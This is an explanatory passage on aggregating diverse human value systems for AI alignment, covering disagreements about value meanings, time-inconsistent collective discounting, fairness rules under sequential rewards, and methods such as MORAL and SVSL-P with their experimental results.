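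Some decisions don't have to be shared. For example, a travel app can recommend different trains to the comfort, time and cost groups. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) similarly argues that developers should align AI systems with particular groups of users. However, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) warns that handling disagreement in an ad hoc way could create conflict between groups, or between the AI systems that represent them.

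A railway, on the other hand, needs one timetable. Suppose the three groups vote on it, with votes in proportion to their size. The comfort group has 262 of the 388 votes, so it always wins, and the timetable will probably be close to the one the railway would have chosen using the single comfort-based value system. The railway can still learn from the three value systems that the timetable may suit business travellers and people on tight budgets badly, and could then offer an express service or cheaper tickets.

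### When people disagree about what a value means

All of this assumes a shared grounding, that is, agreement on what each value means. If people disagree, the program has to use a definition that some of them reject before it takes their priorities into account.

Suppose ten travellers compare the comfort of a direct train that runs hourly with that of a train that runs every 15 minutes but requires a change. Seven say the direct train is more comfortable, and three say the other is. A shared grounding can match at most seven of their judgements, so the highest achievable coherence for this pair is 0.7, and the program uses the majority's meaning of comfort.

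One of the other three cares only about comfort and chooses the frequent train, which is also cheaper. By the majority's definition, this traveller has picked the less comfortable train, so the program may put them in the group that cares about cost. It would then be treating a disagreement about what comfort is as a disagreement about how much comfort matters.

The perfect coherence in the Swiss study does not show how widely travellers shared its definitions of values such as comfort. The study applied the same definitions to everyone, so the figure shows only that the networks learned them. To find out whether travellers agreed, a survey would have to present several people with the same trains and ask directly which they considered more comfortable.

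Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning a separate grounding for each agent in future work. This would respect what each value means to each person, but people's weights could no longer be compared. Without comparisons on single values from each person, a program could also explain someone's entire ranking simply by labelling it "comfort" and giving that value a weight of one.

Splitting comfort into two values, as Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest for security, may work better here. Apollo's two-class model treats changes and headway separately, and its estimates imply that avoiding one change is worth about 50 minutes of headway to the first class but only about 18 to the second. This difference is much larger than the statistical error in the estimates, and it affects the comparisons that the researchers left open, in which one train has fewer changes and the other a shorter headway.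 A single comfort function must apply the same trade-off to both classes. If "directness" and "frequency" were separate values, everyone could agree on which train is more direct and which is more frequent, and each class could weight the two values differently.

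## What changes when choices unfold over time?

In the Swiss survey, each train connection was a single option. A driver who decides at every junction needs a policy, and programs usually learn policies from a reward for each step. For sequential decisions, an aggregate value system is therefore easiest to use if it is one reward function for the whole society.

Such a function exists when the agents share a reward vector, have linear weights and discount the future at the same rate. Let Wⱼ be agent j's weights, W̄ the average weights of the n agents, and Rₜ the reward vector at step t. Agent j's reward for that step is the weighted sum Wⱼ · Rₜ. The agents' total for a trajectory is

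sum over j of (sum over t of γᵗ Wⱼ · Rₜ) = sum over t of γᵗ (sum over j of Wⱼ) · Rₜ

= n × (sum over t of γᵗ W̄ · Rₜ).

So the average weights rank trajectories in the same order as the sum of the travellers' scores, just as they did for single options. Ana, Ben and Carla have average weights of about (0.567, 0.433). With these weights, the three stretches of the short route score −0.543, −0.787 and −0.557, which add up to −1.887. Three times that is −5.66, which matches the earlier sum of the travellers' scores for the route. A standard algorithm could train a policy for the shared car using only the average weights.

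The first line of the calculation moves γᵗ outside the sum over agents, which is only possible if they all have the same γ.

### Agents who discount at different rates

Suppose two agents count equally, but one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. If they plan together today, the patient agent's share of the total weight depends on how far ahead they look:

| Steps from now | Patient agent's factor | Impatient agent's factor | Patient agent's share |
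|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

Today's plan gives the patient agent 64 per cent of the weight in the next step's decision. But if the two agents restart with equal weights when that step arrives, the patient agent's share falls back to 50 per cent, and they may abandon the plan.

An example by Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how badly this can end. At every step, the choice is to work or to play. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Pitis describes these as two motives within one agent, but they could just as well belong to two people. Adding up the discounted rewards gives:

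| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But at the second step the same calculation gives the same table, so the best plan is again to play once and then work. The pair keeps postponing work and so always plays, which it ranks as the worst of the four plans.

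### How general is the problem?

Economists had found the same pattern in households and committees. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, who maximise the sum of their utilities. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both offers are delayed by a day, the totals become 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. Together they are more impatient about today than about the future, even though each is consistent alone.

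Jackson and Yariv prove that this *present bias* affects every weighted sum that includes people with different discount factors, at least when those people all get the same utility from each period's outcome. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor for a reward t steps away is 1 / (1 + t), the hyperbolic curve that researchers often use to model individuals who procrastinate. A program that learned from such a society's joint decisions could easily misclassify disagreement between the members as weakness of will.

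Replacing the sum with another rule doesn't help much. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) proves that every Pareto efficient, non-dictatorial way of aggregating utility functions is time-inconsistent whenever time preferences differ. Non-dictatorial voting leads to intransitive decisions instead.

People are also often inconsistent over time when they choose for a group. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), people acted as social planners for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the planners showed a present bias and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. A program that learned an aggregation rule from judgements like these would probably learn the inconsistency too.

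Pitis proves a similar result for Markov decision processes, and the core of the argument is short. Compare two policies that the society could follow from the next step onwards. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be how much more each of two agents values the first policy, judged at the next step. If the agents and the society all maximise expected value, and the society is indifferent whenever both agents are, then Harsanyi's theorem makes the society's difference w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ for some fixed weights. Judged one step earlier, the society discounts this difference by its own factor γ. But the society's difference must also equal the weighted sum of the differences that the agents see from that earlier step. So

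γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂) = w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂.

If the second agent is indifferent between two policies, then Δ₂ = 0 and the equation requires γ = γ₁. If the first agent is indifferent between two other policies, the equation requires γ = γ₂. Unless one agent has a weight of zero, both conditions can hold only if the agents have the same discount factor.

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action. When the agents' discount factors differ, no Markovian reward can represent the society and satisfy all of these conditions, even if every agent's own reward is Markovian.

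### Keeping the plan by remembering the past

Pitis avoids the impossibility by letting the society's weights depend on its history. After each step, the program multiplies every agent's weight by that agent's own discount factor. In the example, the weights after one step are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the pair now starts work as planned.

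The same solution can be written as a reward. Suppose the society's discount factor is 0.9. The weight on work then stays at 1, and the weight on play is multiplied by 0.5 / 0.9 at each step. Play is worth 0.50 at the first step, 0.28 at the second and 0.15 at the third, while work is always worth 0.30. The program needs to add only one number per agent to its description of the state. If the discount factors were constant, counting steps would be enough, but Pitis also allows them to depend on the state and action. When they do, the program has to keep track of past states and actions.

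This seems to contradict Jackson and Yariv's theorem, since the rule is consistent and nobody is a dictator. Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, explain why it doesn't. They argue that the theorem runs together three properties:

- **Stationarity:** delaying two plans by the same amount of time never changes which one the society prefers.
- **Time invariance:** the society evaluates the future in the same way at every date.
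- **Time consistency:** the society doesn't reverse a plan when the time comes to carry it out.

Stationarity and time invariance together imply time consistency. A society whose members discount differently can't have stationary preferences, but it can be time-consistent if its preferences are not time-invariant. If the pair restarts with equal weights at every step, its preferences are time-invariant but inconsistent. Carrying the shifting weights forward makes them consistent, but the pair then treats the tenth step differently from the first.

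Consistency has a drawback, however. By the tenth step the patient agent has more than 99 per cent of the weight, even though the impatient agent then cares as much about that step as it did about the first. Pitis points out that a fully consistent rule makes the first period's preferences decisive for all time. This would be a strange way to govern a city, because later residents would live under weights chosen before they arrived.

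Pitis's compromise, *historical discounting*, gradually forgets the past. At each step, the new weight is

η × (old weight × agent's discount factor / society's discount factor) + (1 − η) × original weight.

At η = 1 the society keeps its first plan forever, and at η = 0 it restarts at every step. At η = 0.95 in the work-and-play example, play is worth 0.29 at the second step, so the pair plays once and then works. The impatient agent's weight settles at about 0.11. At η = 0.5, the value of play never falls below about 0.35, and the pair procrastinates forever again. The compromise therefore prevents endless procrastination in this example only if η is high enough that the society forgets slowly.

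A program can't learn from the members' choices whether a society should keep its plan or restart. Millner and Heal argue that if individuals maximise discounted utility, revealed preference gives no guidance on whether a society should be time-consistent or time-invariant. It also doesn't determine the society's own discount factor, which Pitis leaves open as a normative question.

### Maximin and the Nash product

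Even with a common discount factor, rules other than the sum work poorly with step-by-step rewards. Suppose Ana and Carla share a car for two days, and only one can use it each day. Whoever uses it gains 1, and the other gains nothing.

| Who uses the car | Ana's total | Carla's total | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ana | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, Carla | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
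| Carla, Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla, Carla | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, or the Nash product with a fallback of zero for both people, the best plan is to take turns. To reproduce this, the second day's reward would have to be higher for giving the car to Carla if Ana had it on the first day, and higher for giving it to Ana if Carla had it. A reward that depends only on the day and on who gets the car can't do both. With unequal discounting, the program only had to track the time, but here it has to track what each person has already received.

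A learning algorithm can maximise the lowest total by adding everyone's running total to the state and rewarding each step by how much it raises the minimum. If Ana uses the car first, her day earns a reward of 0 and Carla's earns 1. The method is exact for this example, but the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. With 15 agents whose totals can each take 11 values, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ combinations of totals.

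Running totals also commit the society to one interpretation of fairness. Suppose Ana and Carla toss a coin and the winner gets the car on both days. Each expects a total of 1, so the minimum of the expected totals is 1, the same as when they take turns. But one of them will end up with nothing, so the expected minimum is 0. A program trained on running totals maximises the expected minimum, so it ranks taking turns above the coin toss, while a rule that compares expected totals ranks them equally.

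Summing makes this choice unnecessary because the expected sum always equals the sum of the expectations. Pitis notes that Harsanyi's theorem excludes non-linear rules when the agents and the society all maximise expected value. A society that uses maximin or the Nash product must therefore enlarge the state or compare whole policies, as Policy Aggregation does.

### Learning from teachers who nearly agree

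The difficulties so far arise even if every agent's reward is known. The earliest of the three methods below pools the agents' behaviour and learns only from that.

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, ask when this makes sense. They assume that each agent's weights are a single true set of weights, w*, plus random noise. Each agent follows the best policy for its own weights, and the program receives one trajectory from each.

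The benchmark is the *uniform mixture*, a policy that picks one agent at random and acts as that agent would for the whole trajectory. For the three travellers, it takes the short route two times in three and the highway otherwise, with an average alignment of −1.90 for efficiency and −1.73 for sustainability. Since rewards are linear, any policy with these averages scores the same as the mixture under any weights, including the unknown w*. The program therefore only needs to match the averages in the pooled data. Two existing inverse reinforcement learning methods do this, one of them based on maximum entropy.

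No agent has to supply anything cardinal, but the method needs many agents. To be within ε of the mixture's score with probability 1 − δ, the theorem asks for at least

72 × ln(2/δ) × d / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

agents, where d is the number of features. With three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is about 319,000 agents, each observed for 45 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, but mention an earlier system for ethical dilemmas with data from 1.3 million people.

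The mixture is close to the best policy if the noise is small, but a gap can remain no matter how many agents there are, because some of them follow inferior policies. For example, if w* were the travellers' average weights, the mixture would score about −1.83, while always taking the highway would score −1.71.

In the worst case, no program can find w* and close the gap. Noothigattu and colleagues proved this after spending significant effort trying to prove the opposite. Their proof starts with three options. One is moderately good on two values, and the other two are each very good on one value and poor on the other. With equal true weights the balanced option is best, but noise can lead a third of the agents to choose each option. A different set of true weights, with a different best option, produces exactly the same split, so even infinite data couldn't distinguish the two cases. The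 researchers do recover the best policy in a special case with only one state, provided the data identify it.

The more important limitation for a society is the assumption that disagreement is noise. Noothigattu and colleagues defend it with the philosopher John Rawls's analogy between morality and grammar. People might share moral rules but fail to follow them, just as speakers share grammatical rules but make mistakes when they are tired or distracted. That could be true of some moral judgements. But the method does not separate people into groups with different values, and even if Carla cares about fuel after careful thought, it treats her weights as an error relative to the true weights, which may be closer to Ana's and Ben's.

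### MORAL and the judge who sets the weights

A year later, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, presented a method that keeps the demonstrators separate. Its name stands for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, and it has two stages. In the first, inverse reinforcement learning produces one reward function for each demonstrator. In the second, the program learns how much weight to give each of these functions:

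1. It starts with a wide range of possible weights and trains a policy on their average.
2. It picks two trajectories from the policy's recent experience and asks a judge which is better. It chooses a pair for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.
3. It updates the probabilities of the different weights, using the Bradley-Terry model, and continues training the policy on the new average.
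4. It returns to step 2 until it has used up its questions.

MORAL's method is very close to the simplest version of the 2026 proposal to learn an aggregation function over agents' value systems. Each demonstrator supplies one scoring function, and the program learns one weight per demonstrator. The proposal leaves open whose choices the weights should come from, while MORAL uses those of a single judge.

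That judge also solves the problem of units. Suppose the first stage makes Carla's reward function ten times too large. To match the judge's answers, the second stage has to make her weight about ten times smaller, which cancels the error. Peschl and colleagues still divide each reward function by the size of the total reward that the demonstrator's imitated policy earns, mainly to keep the learning stable. The judge provides the comparison between people by deciding how much of one demonstrator's goal to give up for another's.

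The result is therefore only as impartial as the judge. If Carla were the judge and considered only her own interests, the best fit would put all the weight on her reward function. Using several judges would avoid this, but combining their answers is another aggregation problem.

The other difference is that MORAL's reward functions have no components for named values such as safety or efficiency. They are neural networks that reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour. Someone could tell from the weights on these functions that the policy follows Ana more than Carla, but not that it puts efficiency ahead of sustainability. In the 2026 proposal, each agent's function would be a weighted sum of named values, so any weighted sum of those functions would be one too.

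Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds, with simulated demonstrators and judges. In one of them, Emergency, an agent can rescue six lost people or spend time at a fire extinguisher. The program used 50 demonstrations to learn about rescuing people, and the researchers wrote the reward for firefighting by hand. After 25 questions, the policy saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 on the fire task. A standard method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people but scored 12.3 on the fire task.

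The second world, Delivery, is a better test of disagreement. One demonstrator helped people and another cleaned tiles. The researchers again supplied a third reward, this time for delivering packages. They varied the judge's priorities among the three tasks, and the learned policies mostly matched the judge's target ratios. When they made even a tenth of the judge's answers random, the match became much worse.

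Both demonstrators in Delivery avoided stepping on vases. In a further experiment without the delivery reward, the judge always preferred the trajectory in which more vases broke, yet the policy broke fewer vases as training went on. Because the weights can't be negative, the judge could shift influence between the demonstrators but couldn't reverse a preference they shared. This is a useful safeguard, but it would also preserve a prejudice that all the demonstrators shared.

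### Learning the groups and their policies together

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combine named values with sequential decisions in an algorithm called SVSL-P, which extends their method for one-off choices. SVSL-P learns a reward vector that everyone shares, a small number of groups with their own weights, and a policy for each group.

Policies need extra care because a reward function can predict people's comparisons well and still lead to terrible behaviour. The comparisons cover only certain trajectories. A policy that maximises the learned reward may find others for which the reward is badly wrong, so SVSL-P keeps asking the agents about what its own policies do:

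1. **Initial clustering.** The program runs the earlier algorithm on a fixed set of comparisons between trajectories. It stops when representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85.
2. **Exploration.** It picks the weights of one of its current groups at random, acts in the simulation as its policy recommends for those weights, with some random actions, and stores the experience.
3. **Questions to agents.** At regular intervals, it selects pairs of trajectories from this experience and some agents at random. These agents compare the trajectories on each value and overall.
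4. **Regrouping.** With the new answers, the program sorts the agents and refits the groups as the earlier algorithm did. It also merges two groups if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.
5. **Policy update.** It recalculates the rewards of the stored experience and uses them to improve the policy. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.

The program trains one policy network, which takes the state and a group's weights as inputs. The network recommends different actions for different weights, such as safe actions for a group that cares mostly about safety. Because all the groups share this network, experience collected for one group can improve the policies of the others.

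The score that balances representativeness and conciseness also changed, because the 2025 version drops to zero if any two groups are identical. SVSL-P instead minimises

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

Adding 1 in the denominator makes near-duplicate groups much less costly and gives priority to predicting the agents' preferences.

### Firefighters and a car

The first test used a smaller version of the Firefighters simulation, with five actions and 400 states. The researchers created five value systems that led to different efficient policies and gave each to three simulated agents, making 15 in all. In the second test, the Multivalued Car, a car has to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumps (comfort). This society had 28 simulated agents, two for each of 14 value systems.

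The researchers compared SVSL-P with two other methods. SVSL is the earlier algorithm, which learns from the fixed comparisons only, followed by ordinary policy training. PbMORL learns a reward vector and a policy for any weights, but it doesn't look for groups, so the researchers assigned each agent to the best of a set of evenly spaced weights afterwards. These are averages over ten runs, on comparisons that the researchers had held back from the initial data:

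| Simulation and method | Representativeness | Coherence of each value | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, SVSL | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 46.65 |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 0.17 |
| Car, SVSL | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 18.56 |
| Car, PbMORL | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 1.78 |
| Car, SVSL-P | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 1.52 |

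The values are professionalism and proximity for Firefighters, and achievement, safety and comfort for the car. For each possible set of weights, the best of the groups' policies may fall short of the best policy in a reference set. *Maximum utility loss* is the largest of these shortfalls.

In Firefighters, SVSL predicted the agents' comparisons well, but its policies performed poorly. It reproduced 91.5 per cent of the comparisons, only slightly fewer than PbMORL. In episodes of at most 50 steps, with rewards between −1 and 1, its policies lost almost one point per step. Judged by representativeness alone, the two methods would have seemed equally good.

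SVSL-P was clearly the best method in Firefighters. It could use up to ten groups, but found four in eight of the ten runs and five in the other two. In the car simulation it compressed the 14 value systems into four to six groups and still predicted about 91 per cent of preferences. Its lead over PbMORL was much smaller there. The difference in utility loss was 0.26, which could be chance, because each method's results had a standard deviation of more than 0.6 across runs. SVSL-P had a larger advantage in coherence, especially for safety. Coherence matters if people are going to interpret the weights in terms of safety and comfort.

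A policy is on the *Pareto front* if no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. In Firefighters, whose true front was known, only 47.1 per cent of the policies for SVSL-P's groups were exactly on it, compared with 40.8 per cent for PbMORL. The low utility loss shows that the rest were usually close. Sometimes two groups with different weights had the same policy. Their members disagreed about some trajectories but wanted the same behaviour, so a planner interested only in behaviour could have merged the groups. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm should do this automatically.

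### What the experiments leave out

All the agents were simulated and shared the same grounding. Their preferences came from the kind of weighted sum that the program was trying to learn, and they could answer any number of questions. Under the published settings for Firefighters, the program showed 300 pairs of trajectories to 11 agents in each of 400 rounds. That makes 1.32 million judgements, or about 88,000 for each firefighter. Every judgement included an answer for each value as well as an overall preference. By comparison, the Swiss travellers answered nine questions each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that their agents have to answer only for their own value systems, while PbMORL requires preferences under arbitrary weights. They also say that real applications would need fewer questions.

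The simulations contain one decision-maker at a time, so nobody's actions affect anyone else. In real traffic, if everyone who cares about efficiency followed the same policy through the city centre, the centre would become slower and the policy would stop being efficient. Even if the value system were perfectly accurate, the best policy for a group would depend on its size and on what the other groups did.

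SVSL-P also does not produce an aggregate value system for the whole society, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out. Getting a single policy from the groups' value systems looks easy, since a planner could average the groups' weights in proportion to group size and give the result to the policy network. All the agents in each simulation also had the same discount factor, so the average would represent the sum of their scores.

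But the sum would be in units that nobody chose. As in the Swiss study, the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is. During training, the researchers replace the labels 0 and 1 with 0.1 and 0.9 to prevent overfitting, so the target gap for every clear preference is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, whatever the size of the real difference. Since rewards must add up over the steps of a trajectory, the network can't give every pair this gap and learns a compromise. The compromise can predict each group's choices well, but it doesn't show how much one group would lose for another's gain.
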